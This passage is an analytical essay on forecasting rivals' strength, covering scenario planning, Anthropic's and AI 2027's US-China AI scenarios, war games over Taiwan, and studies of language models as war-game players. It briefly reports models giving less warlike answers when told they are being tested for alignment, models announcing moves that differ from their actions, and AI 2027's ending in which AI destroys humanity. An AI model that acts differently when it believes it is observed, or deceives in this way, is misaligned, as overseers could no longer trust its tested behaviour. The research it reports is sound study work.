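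The council's outlook on energy shifted in a similar way. In its 2008 edition, published months after oil hit a record price, it expected scarcity. By 2012, with shale drilling under way, it was writing about American energy independence. In both cases, the latest few years strongly influenced its view of the next twenty.

The 2021 edition, which looked ahead to 2040, described a wide range of futures, including a revival of the democracies, a world adrift, and one in which the United States and China traded heavily while they competed. Some were hopeful or fairly dull, but the edition gave no probabilities. No edition has followed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was closing the group that wrote the reports and accused it of pursuing a political agenda.

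### What a detailed story does to judgement

Suppose an analyst writes a story in which China takes the lead in AI in six steps. Chinese engineers perfect their own lithography machines, factories raise output, the best laboratories get the chips, American progress slows, a Chinese model comes out on top, and the army puts it to use. Each step has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

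0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26

Every step sounds probable, so a reader may well conclude that the whole story is probable. Adding a seventh step with an 80 per cent chance would lower the story's overall chance to 21 per cent, but might make the story more convincing.

At a forecasting conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second probability can't be higher, because relations are suspended in both cases. Yet the typical answer was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the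 suspension, and the respondents seem to have judged how convincing that reason was instead of how likely the events were.

The arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction, because a scenario can be improbable even when its outcome is not. If a scenario that ends in a Chinese lead has a 26 per cent chance, the total chance of a Chinese lead may be higher, since China might take the lead in other ways. If eight mutually exclusive scenarios end that way and each has a 5 per cent chance, the outcome has a 40 per cent chance.

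Working through several stories causes a different error, in which people tend to give each route to an event a sizeable probability and never check the total. Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts for his 2005 book on expert judgement. Some considered the future of Canada, including the chance that Quebec would leave, and others the future of Japan. They gave probabilities to a few broad outcomes, then worked through more detailed stories of how each might come about and judged the probabilities again. Exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but after the exercise they added up to well over 1. The experts had mostly raised their probabilities for dramatic changes, which mostly did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

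The exercise most misled the experts who usually forecast best. Tetlock called them foxes, people who draw on many ideas, and contrasted them with hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. Foxes are readier to change their minds. According to an online summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment*, when a result surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59 per cent as far as the laws of probability required, while hedgehogs moved theirs 19 per cent. The same openness leads foxes to see merit in too many scenarios at once.

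Suppose an analyst ends a scenario-planning exercise by assigning probabilities of 60 per cent to an American lead in 2040, 40 per cent to a Chinese lead and 50 per cent to no clear leader. These add up to 150 per cent, so she divides each by 1.5 to get 40, 27 and 33 per cent. The probabilities are now consistent, but they are still biased if she wrote five scenarios about Chinese dominance and none about the other outcomes.

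### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Supporters of scenario planning mostly claim that considering several futures cures overconfidence. Phadnis and colleagues found two earlier experiments on this, with conflicting results. Paul Schoemaker had business students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share, and they gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. But he had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges on a second try anyway. Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group and found that psychology students became more confident about forecasts fifty years ahead after reading scenarios.

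The transport workshops used real experts and real decisions. At a state transport department, 55 per cent of the judgements changed during the workshop, either in the recommendation or in how sure the expert was. The share of recommendations in favour of a project fell from 80 to 73 per cent. At an ocean port, where the researchers could measure average confidence, it barely changed, from 0.811 before the workshop to 0.814 after. Experts came to favour a project more if they had found it useful in their assigned future, and less if they had found it useless. They also came to prefer investments that left more options open. These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies needed the results, but the pattern suggests that scenarios shifted experts' judgements in the direction of their content without making the experts more or less sure overall.

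Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) measured accuracy in a much larger test, reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount in probability, or no training. The scenario training taught people to imagine more possibilities and warned against overpredicting change and giving probabilities that total more than 1, the errors Tetlock had found. Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and those with probability training were more accurate still. Among people working alone, the average Brier scores (lower is better) for forecasts made in a question's first week were about 0.22 with no training, 0.21 with scenario training and 0.20 with probability training.

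The gains were small, and the questions stayed open for about three months on average. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that hardly anyone forecasting five years ahead does appreciably better than chance or a simple extrapolation. He still thought it sensible to look for early signs of particular scenarios, a more modest use of them than predicting which one will happen.

The same scenario exercise can therefore broaden an analyst's view and exaggerate her fears. When she compares rival countries, the effect depends largely on which futures are included and whether anyone assigns them probabilities.

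### Two futures for 2028

Anthropic published its two scenarios for American and Chinese AI in May 2026. Its argument depends on America's advantage in chips. According to an analysis it cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close anyway by using restricted American chips, through smuggling or by renting data centres abroad, and by training their models on the answers of American ones, which is called distillation. If Washington closes both routes, Anthropic thinks the chip advantage will compound, because a laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments and will increasingly have its own models do the research.

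In the first scenario, Washington acts, and in 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead with a growing lead, so China does not match the best 2028 systems until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does not act. Chinese models are a few months behind, but Beijing spreads them quickly through the economy and the armed forces, its hackers become more dangerous, and cheap Chinese data centres win customers in poorer countries.

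In the alarming scenario, China's models remain a few months behind America's, which is roughly the gap that testers measure today. The danger comes from what China does with its models. Anthropic's introduction makes China sound stronger than it is in the scenario. It describes Chinese companies "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the scenario they do neither.

China's chip industry stays weak in both scenarios, which differ only in American policy. They leave out a future in which Washington tightens its controls and China makes advanced chips anyway, perhaps because of the controls. Anthropic addresses this possibility, arguing that Beijing invested heavily in chips for years before the controls, with little success. That is a fair reason to think this future unlikely, but a planner choosing between policies would still want to know what happens in it. The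 scenarios also omit a future in which powerful AI arrives later than 2028.

Anthropic included a favourable future, the American lead it hopes for. It gave neither scenario a probability and described both as illustrations of how today's policy could shape 2028. They work well as illustrations, but a reader who accepts that there are two possible futures, one much worse than the other, has already accepted most of the policy, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

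### Ding's objections

In ChinAI, Ding disputed seven of the paper's assumptions, including that there are only two possible futures. He thinks several others are more likely than either, though he did not write them out. He also doubts that the world will divide into an American AI system and a Chinese one, since the American company Perplexity already lets its subscribers use a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. He doubts that Chinese technology would spread Chinese politics, too. American officials once wrongly expected the internet to make China, Russia and Iran freer.

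Ding's objection to the timetable is easier to check. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sixteen months later, the company gave the date as 2028. Ding jokes that such AI has been two years away since he entered the field in 2017. A long record of such delays would be a reason to doubt the forecasters, but they rarely publish one.

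Ding also questions whether China would win on adoption if its models equaled America's, noting that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. On safety, Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without enough testing. Ding replies that theoretical work on such races has produced mixed results, and that tighter chip controls would themselves make cooperation with China harder. He sees some merit in the claim that Beijing might get early access to a Chinese laboratory's most dangerous hacking model, because Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the government.

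In the most direct reply on the page, a reader admires Ding's book but thinks he gives one sentence to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, and dismisses it. Evidence published since then, which also bears on *AI 2027* below, supports the reader on the pace of progress. It is less relevant to Ding's main argument, that armies and industries need years to reorganise around a technology however good it gets. It also doesn't justify the choice of only two futures, because very fast progress could lead to many more.

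### The Chinese rival in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in April, is the most widely discussed AI scenario so far. It describes events almost month by month, from clumsy AI assistants in 2025 to a system that outperforms people at every mental task at the end of 2027. Its five writers, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, say their goal is predictive accuracy, so readers can fairly judge the story as a forecast.

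The leading American company in the story is "OpenBrain", and its Chinese rival is "DeepCent". In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent is about six months behind. Beijing then begins to merge its laboratories' research into one project. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, and by August DeepCent is two months behind.

China's two-month lag is larger than it sounds. By August, OpenBrain's AI systems are improving its methods 25 times as fast as human researchers alone would, compared with 10 times for DeepCent. At OpenBrain's speed, two months bring about four years of ordinary progress in methods. In the story, China's lag shrinks in months while the gap in capability grows, which could happen with any lag measured in time if progress speeds up.

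Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the six-month figure in the notes to the scenario. DeepSeek's R1 came out only a month after the OpenAI model it matched, but they assumed that OpenAI had held something similar in private for a few months before that. The assumption has held up, since tests in mid-2026 also showed a lag of about half a year. The scenario's 12 per cent for computing power is slightly higher than Epoch AI's 10 per cent, a signed error of about +0.18, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

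The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate so far. Moonshot and DeepSeek were still releasing rival models in the autumn of 2026, with no sign of a merger. For the rest of the Chinese storyline to happen, Beijing must pool the research, its spies must get deep inside an American company, the theft must succeed, American retaliation must fail, and the Chinese laboratory must use the stolen model to speed up its research. If each of these five steps has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 3 per cent. The scenario gives no probabilities for them.

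The AI 2027 forecasters published probability estimates for the technical milestones in their scenario. For human-level AI, 2027 was their single most likely year but not their middle estimate, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 per cent to the years before 2027, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 to 2028, 10 to 2029, and less to each year after. Her most likely year is 2027, yet she sees only a one in four chance that human-level AI will arrive by the end of that year, and her middle estimate is the end of 2029. The scenario needed a date, so the AI 2027 forecasters used their most likely year. Many readers assumed that they expected human-level AI by then.

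AI 2027 has two endings. In the one finished first, the race continues and AI systems eventually destroy humanity. In the second, more hopeful ending, the leading company slows down. The writers found this one harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a bad starting position. Both endings branch off after AI has taken over most of the research, so neither covers a world in which progress stalls. The writers did offer prizes for other people's alternatives.

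Concrete scenarios also have advantages. In a story he wrote in 2021, Kokotajlo got a good deal wrong, but he foresaw sweeping chip export controls and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. A claim that DeepCent will be six months behind in mid-2026 can also be proved false, unlike a rating of "contested". And a story can explore how the two sides might react to each other, which a chart of capability gaps would not do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of AI 2027's five authors, considers what Chinese leaders would do if they expected to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, three months after the Americans. They might attack American data centres, or they might seek a deal.

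### How the authors changed their minds

HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, reports that Vice-President JD Vance referred to the scenario in May 2025 while discussing the AI arms race with China. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. The authors moved their forecasts later, then earlier again.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
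|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 among the most likely years; Lifland's middle estimate 2030 |
| Around New Year 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's middle estimate late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's middle estimate mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives even odds of arrival before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the update's authors |

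The forecasts use different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder target, because a company would have to prefer it to the best human researchers in the world working without AI. So the forecasts moved further between April and November than the dates suggest. The January press reports also made the opposite shift sound larger, putting automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

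In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their forecast dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and felt somewhat more confident in them because they had better methods. Less than three months later, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the pace in their 2025 story. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. If nobody deliberately slows down, they now see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

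Much of the change rests on one METR estimate for one company, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Most of the simpler methods in the update gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though some of them use Anthropic's own figures or the same METR estimate. The update contains no new estimate of the gap between the countries. It warns that Beijing could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself, so the theft has remained in the scenario through every revision of the dates.

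*Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. It includes a complaint that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Mowshowitz would reject any plan that fails if the crucial events come in 2027, and any plan that fails if they come later. Scenario planners use the same test, which requires a scenario with slow progress. *AI 2027* did not include one, although by January 2026 its own authors expected slower progress.

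## War gaming

A scenario's author decides what both rivals do, whereas a war game's designer writes only the opening situation and the rules, and other people play the two sides. The main reason to run a game instead of writing another scenario is that a player may do something the designer would never have thought of. But games are expensive, so most designers run only a few, and they choose the starting points themselves.

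### How a game works

Every game needs an opening scenario, players, information for them to act on, and a way of judging what their decisions lead to. By convention, Blue is the home side, Red is the rival and White runs the game. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative Washington think tank, published a US–China game in January. Its 15 players, who had backgrounds in policy, politics and defence, split into Red and Blue teams, each acting as a committee that advised its country's leader. At the start of every turn, White told each team what its leader wanted and gave it a report on the situation. The team then worked out what its country should do next.

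White then decides what happened. In some games experienced umpires rely on judgement, which works well for unexpected moves but may vary between umpires. In others White applies fixed rules, often with dice, so that the same move always has the same chance of success. The game produces a record of moves, results and losses, along with the players' reasons, which are often the most useful part.

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) separates war games by purpose. Researchers use experimental games to study how people make decisions. Erik Lin-Greenberg, for example, had teams respond to the loss of a drone in some games and a piloted aircraft in others, to see how the difference affected escalation. Educational games train commanders, and a game about Napoleon's wars can do that without providing evidence about the next war. Analytic games supply evidence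 on a particular military problem, so they need repeated runs and rules based on data. A training game with one disaster after another may be excellent practice, but it doesn't show how often disasters happen.

### Where worst cases enter

Heritage meant its list of forces to match current estimates. It gave China a modest "fractional orbital bombardment system", which carries a warhead partway around the Earth in orbit so it can arrive from an unexpected direction. This assumption may be right, but if it is wrong, nothing the players do can reveal the mistake.

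A war game can also start from the worst case. The think tank CNAS (2024) ran two exercises, one with China slightly ahead in the fighting and one with China slightly behind. In both, the script had China launch a limited nuclear strike on American military targets at the end of the first move. The players could act freely only after that, for two or three turns. This is a sensible way to study how the United States might respond to a nuclear strike, but it can't show how likely one is.

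Sponsors of war games often want to find weaknesses. According to Cancian and colleagues, Pentagon games often focus on difficult cases, even unlikely ones, to test the limits of American forces, and one Air Force game began with a Chinese biological attack. The results are secret, but The Washington Times (2023) reported that analysts and organisers had said China often wins.

Choosing the hardest cases can distort the overall picture even if every game is fair. Suppose one plausible war in ten is a hard case, and China would win 70 per cent of the hard cases and 20 per cent of the others. It would win 25 per cent of all plausible wars. But if four-fifths of the games are about hard cases, China wins 60 per cent of the games, and an official who hears only that figure will overrate China's chances.

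### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Cancian and his co-authors designed a war game for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and wanted outsiders to be able to check its assumptions. They played it 24 times, each time simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They based the speed of the landings on those at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands, and many of the other rules on published weapons data. A typical game lasted six turns, each covering about half a week. The staff then scored it as a Chinese victory, a Chinese defeat or one of three kinds of stalemate, depending largely on whether China held usable ports and airfields.

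For the base scenario the designers gave each assumption its most likely value. They then changed assumptions in other runs.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Most likely values | Two quick Chinese defeats, and one stalemate going against China |
| Optimistic | Some changed in Taiwan's favour | China's landing fleet gone within a week |
| Pessimistic | Some changed in China's favour | Landing fleet could last to the end of a month |
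| Taiwan stands alone | No American intervention | Taiwan falls after about three months, Taiwan News reported |

There was also a very pessimistic set, named "Ragnarok". Across all the runs, China was unlikely to succeed if Taiwan resisted and American forces joined within days, could fight from their bases in Japan, and had enough long-range anti-ship missiles. Even then, the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships.

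In the base scenario, each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of shooting down its target and a ship fires two at each incoming missile, so both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time. With the other rules included, about 6 per cent of subsonic missiles and 7 per cent of supersonic ones hit. In real attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27 per cent. The designers therefore tried a version in which 25 per cent hit. The higher hit rate hurt China more, because China had far more ships within range.

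Test results are often a poor guide to combat. Before the Vietnam War, one American air-to-air missile hit its target in 71 per cent of tests, but in combat it destroyed its target 9 per cent of the time. For another, the figures were 65 and 15 per cent. The base scenario makes a similarly risky assumption, that an American missile called JASSM-ER would have some ability to hit moving ships by 2026. The designers admit that this was very uncertain and would make a large difference. Their "most likely" scenario may therefore have overstated American strength, whereas the Pentagon's hard cases overstate China's.

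CSIS has since run games on a blockade and on nuclear weapons. *Lights Out?*, its report on the blockade, covers 26 runs. In 21 of them, the designers set each side's level of escalation in advance and skipped combinations in which the forces were too unequal to be interesting (full report reprinted by The Republic of Agora, 2025). The nuclear game produced eight cases of nuclear use (reprinted by The Republic of Agora, 2024). In seven, a Chinese team facing defeat on Taiwan used nuclear weapons first, and in the eighth, an American team that wrongly believed it was losing did. CSIS attributes this pattern partly to its own rules for conventional fighting. Rules that favoured China would probably have put American teams under the pressure of defeat more often.

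### What 24 runs can prove

Suppose an event never happens in n independent runs of the same game. If its true chance is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without the event | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 per cent |
| 6 | 39 per cent |
| 24 | 12 per cent |
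| 100 | 3 per cent |

An event that never occurs in 24 runs could still happen in about one war in eight. China won none of the three base runs, but that result alone doesn't rule out China winning most wars fought on those assumptions.

The 24 runs covered different scenarios, so the number of wins depends mostly on which scenarios the designers chose. If they had run "Taiwan stands alone" ten times, China would have won far more of the 24 games, with no change in either side's strength. The useful evidence comes from comparing scenarios, such as those where American aircraft can and can't use bases in Japan. More runs also wouldn't correct a wrong rule. If the game lets Chinese troops land twice as fast as they really could, every run will contain that error.

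### Games about AI

The largest series of war games about advanced AI seems to be RAND's, which deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations for officials, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. Rich Girven, who works on the games, gives a more detailed count of 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in a year, with over 1,400 hours of play. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run.

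The players usually act as the senior committee of the National Security Council, which advises the American president on security. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the group recommends a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario has to be both an acute crisis for the United States and a signpost towards a world transformed by AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another scenario. By the formula above, half of all such groups could still choose a response that no group chose in four runs.

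Players in the scenario about biological threats kept meeting problems that the government lacked the means to handle. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) respond with proposals that include tracking the spread of dangerous AI, improving early warning of outbreaks, and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence. This is useful for planning, but the players all played the American side, so the exercises provide evidence about how Washington might react and very little about how Beijing might.

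In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, four or more teams play rival governments and companies, such as China, the United States, Google and Baidu, racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games over four years. Teams often reached international agreements and then struggled to keep them, stolen or poorly protected technology mattered a great deal, and sudden crises changed the course of play. The evidence is three senior facilitators' recollections, collected in structured interviews, so it is better for identifying patterns than for estimating how often they occur.

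The game starts with a race already under way, so its results can't show that a race is likely. The same caution applies to scenarios based on games. The preparation of *AI 2027*, for example, included about 25 tabletop exercises. If the same race appears in a game and a scenario, both may reflect a single assumption.

### Language models as players

Replacing people with language models makes it practical to run a war game thousands of times. Such a large sample gives a precise measure of how the model behaves, but a government may behave differently.

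In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), models ran eight invented countries for 14 turns while another model worked out the consequences. All five models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, escalated early, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 later models. But people escalate in war games too, so these results don't show that models are more warlike than people.

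*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in the same war game, a crisis near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use an AI weapon to pick targets. Among teams that tried to calm the crisis in the first move, 65 per cent of the human teams took aggressive action in the second, compared with 73 to 86 per cent of the models' teams. The difference between GPT-4's 73 per cent and the human figure is within the margin of error.

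Lamparth and colleagues also told the models that every player on a team was a "strict pacifist", or that every player was an "aggressive sociopath". Neither description made a significant difference to the results, which suggests that the models are unlikely to be much good at playing a particular Chinese leader.

Newer models don't clearly do better. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus with groups of American business students in four simulations, including one on Taiwan. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Because players had three to six options for each decision, random guessing would match the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Both the students and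 the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Gemini and Claude escalated most, and the students were somewhere in the middle.

The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played both sides of 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, both models privately predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

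| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Both times it reached that level, a rule that simulates accidents had raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. The model rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game that had one, often when it was about to lose. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The percentages come from about 14 plays per model, so Claude's rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 19 per cent. Payne had no human players for comparison, and every game ended with a winner, which may have discouraged compromise.

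Models look more restrained when they answer single questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In crises, the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers and nuclear use in under 2 per cent. Game length explains part of the difference from Payne's results. His games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each turn adds up to about 28 per cent over a game. The rest of the difference probably comes from having an opponent who retaliates.

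The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. The gap could reflect prejudice or real differences in policy, and Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell which from their test. The answers do seem to draw on some knowledge of the countries. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers on China's behalf mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But when a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases.

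Models may also behave differently because they think someone is testing them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 21. When he added one sentence telling them they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7, and every model's score went down. A war game run by researchers can look like a test, so the models in it may be more cautious than they would be if a real adviser were using them.

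Designers can also change the result on purpose. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reran an earlier experiment with two simple changes and found much less escalation. That is reassuring for anyone who wants a cautious adviser, but less so for anyone trying to predict a rival's behavior, because designers can increase escalation too.

### Do games anticipate real wars?

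Most professional designers say that war games are not forecasts. Cancian and colleagues write that theirs is "not predictive" and provides data on plausible outcomes. Yet they also conclude that China is unlikely to succeed if their four conditions hold, which is a conditional forecast. Task & Purpose, a military news site, called the game's casualty figures a "prediction". Commanders also act on war game results. Cancian and colleagues cite a report that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, began overhauling how the military would fight after losing a war game. That was reasonable if the game had exposed a real weakness, since a commander can fix a weakness without believing that defeat is likely.

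Supporters of war gaming have some good examples. After the Second World War, Admiral Chester Nimitz said that players at the US Naval War College had foreseen everything in the Pacific war except the kamikaze attacks. But the college had gamed a war with Japan more than a hundred times, so some games were bound to resemble the real one. In July 1990, American commanders rehearsed defending Saudi Arabia against Iraq, and Iraq invaded Kuwait within days. The commanders deserve credit for choosing that scenario, but they chose it before the game, so the game itself didn't predict the invasion. The Sigma games of 1964 are stronger evidence, because the result came from the players' moves. When the team playing the United States bombed North Vietnam, the team playing North Vietnam sent more men south. The United States began its bombing campaign the next year, and North Vietnam responded in much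 the same way.

War games can understate a rival as well as overstate one. In two cases this happened because the people in charge protected their own side. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, an umpire ruled on a dice roll that two Japanese carriers had been sunk. A Japanese admiral overruled him, and Japan lost four carriers in the battle. In a 2002 American exercise, the officer playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet on the first day. The organisers then refloated the ships and restricted what he could do.

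RAND's games of 2014 and 2015 may have made the opposite mistake by overestimating Russia. Russian forces reached the outskirts of a Baltic capital within 60 hours in every run, but in 2022 the Russian army failed to take Kyiv. The comparison is loose because Ukraine is far larger than the Baltic states and had been fighting Russia for eight years. These are all cases that people remember, and there seems to be no full list of games and outcomes from which to calculate a success rate.

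Analysts can still check a game's individual rules if the designers have published them. Between late 2023 and early 2025, Houthi forces in Yemen repeatedly fired missiles and drones at American warships and, by the US Navy's account, hit none. That fits the CSIS base scenario better than the version in which a quarter of missiles get through. The Houthis fired far fewer at a time than China could, so this is only a partial test.

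## How overstatement and understatement enter an assessment

Projections, net assessments and war games all depend on guessed figures, such as how many AI chips a rival will make next year. The analyst's own reasoning, the rival's secrecy and an employer with a budget to defend can all skew these guesses, and most of these influences can push them either up or down.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

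Suppose an analyst has to give her ministry a single number for the chips a rival will make. If the true number is higher, the country is unprepared and loses c_u for every chip she missed. If it is lower, the country wastes c_o for every chip that never existed. Raising her figure by one chip adds c_o to the bill when the true number lies below it, and saves c_u when the true number lies above it. She should keep raising the figure until the expected cost equals the expected saving:

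c_o × F = c_u × (1 − F), so F = c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o)

Here F is the probability she assigns to the true number being below her figure. If missing a chip is nine times as bad as counting one that doesn't exist, F is 0.9 and the best figure is her 90th percentile. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best figure is her median. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, credits the result to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. The formula can also give a low figure. A government that feared starting an arms race, and so thought overestimating three times as bad as underestimating, should use the 25th percentile.

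Suppose a ministry's analysts have a median estimate that a rival will make 50,000 chips, and see a one in ten chance that it will make more than 100,000. If preparing for too few chips is nine times as harmful as preparing for too many, the ministry should prepare for 100,000. That is sound planning, but 100,000 is twice the analysts' median estimate. Figures chosen this way should be too high nine times in ten, and ten independent ones would all be too high about 35 per cent of the time, even if nobody's beliefs were biased.

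An unlabelled planning figure can also grow as it passes between offices. If the next office mistakes 100 thousand for a median and adds the same margin again, it prepares for 200 thousand. The original analysts would have put the chance of reaching 200 thousand at about one in 200, assuming their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

An honest "best estimate" can mean several things, such as a mean or a median. With the same numbers, the analysts' mean is about 58 thousand, because a few very high possibilities pull it up. An analyst who always reports means will therefore show an average signed error of about +0.15 without being biased. Gneiting simulated a more extreme case, in which people predicted a daily price that was usually small and occasionally enormous. One forecaster knew exactly how the price behaved and gave its mean each day, while another always answered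 0.05. The second had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because that score rewards medians, but the first had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61). Anyone who asks for a best estimate of a rival's strength and picks a scoring rule years later risks the same confusion between means and medians.

An analyst may also be influenced by the consequences for herself rather than for her country. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, describe pressure on agencies to change their tolerance for misses and false alarms each time someone blames them. An agency that has just missed an attack will be quicker to raise an alarm about the next rival, and one that has just exaggerated a weapons programme will be slower to do so, whatever that rival has done.

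By the same reasoning, an analyst deciding whether to issue a warning should do so whenever the probability of the threat exceeds c_o ÷ (c_u + c_o), which is 10 per cent when c_u is nine times c_o. If every threat she warned about had a probability just above 10 per cent, about nine warnings in ten would prove false, but she would still have been right to issue them. A minister who hears the warning but not the probability will probably think she considers the threat likely.

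### Caution at every step

Analysts cannot look up a rival's computing power, so they estimate it by multiplying other quantities. These might be the number of chipmaking machines, the wafers each machine processes in a year, the working chips on each wafer, the computing power of each chip, and the share of the time the chips run. Suppose each of the five is uncertain, independent of the others, and has a 90th percentile 1.47 times its median (a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale). An analyst who prudently uses the 90th percentile for each gets an estimate about 6.8 times the median, because the five factors of 1.47 multiply together.

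Five independent factors are rarely all high at once, so the true 90th percentile of the result is only 2.4 times the median. Her stacked figure is near the 99.8th percentile, so the rival has about a 1 in 500 chance of exceeding it. For n such factors, the stacked figure is e^(0.384 × n) times the median, while the true 90th percentile is e^(0.384 × √n) times the median.

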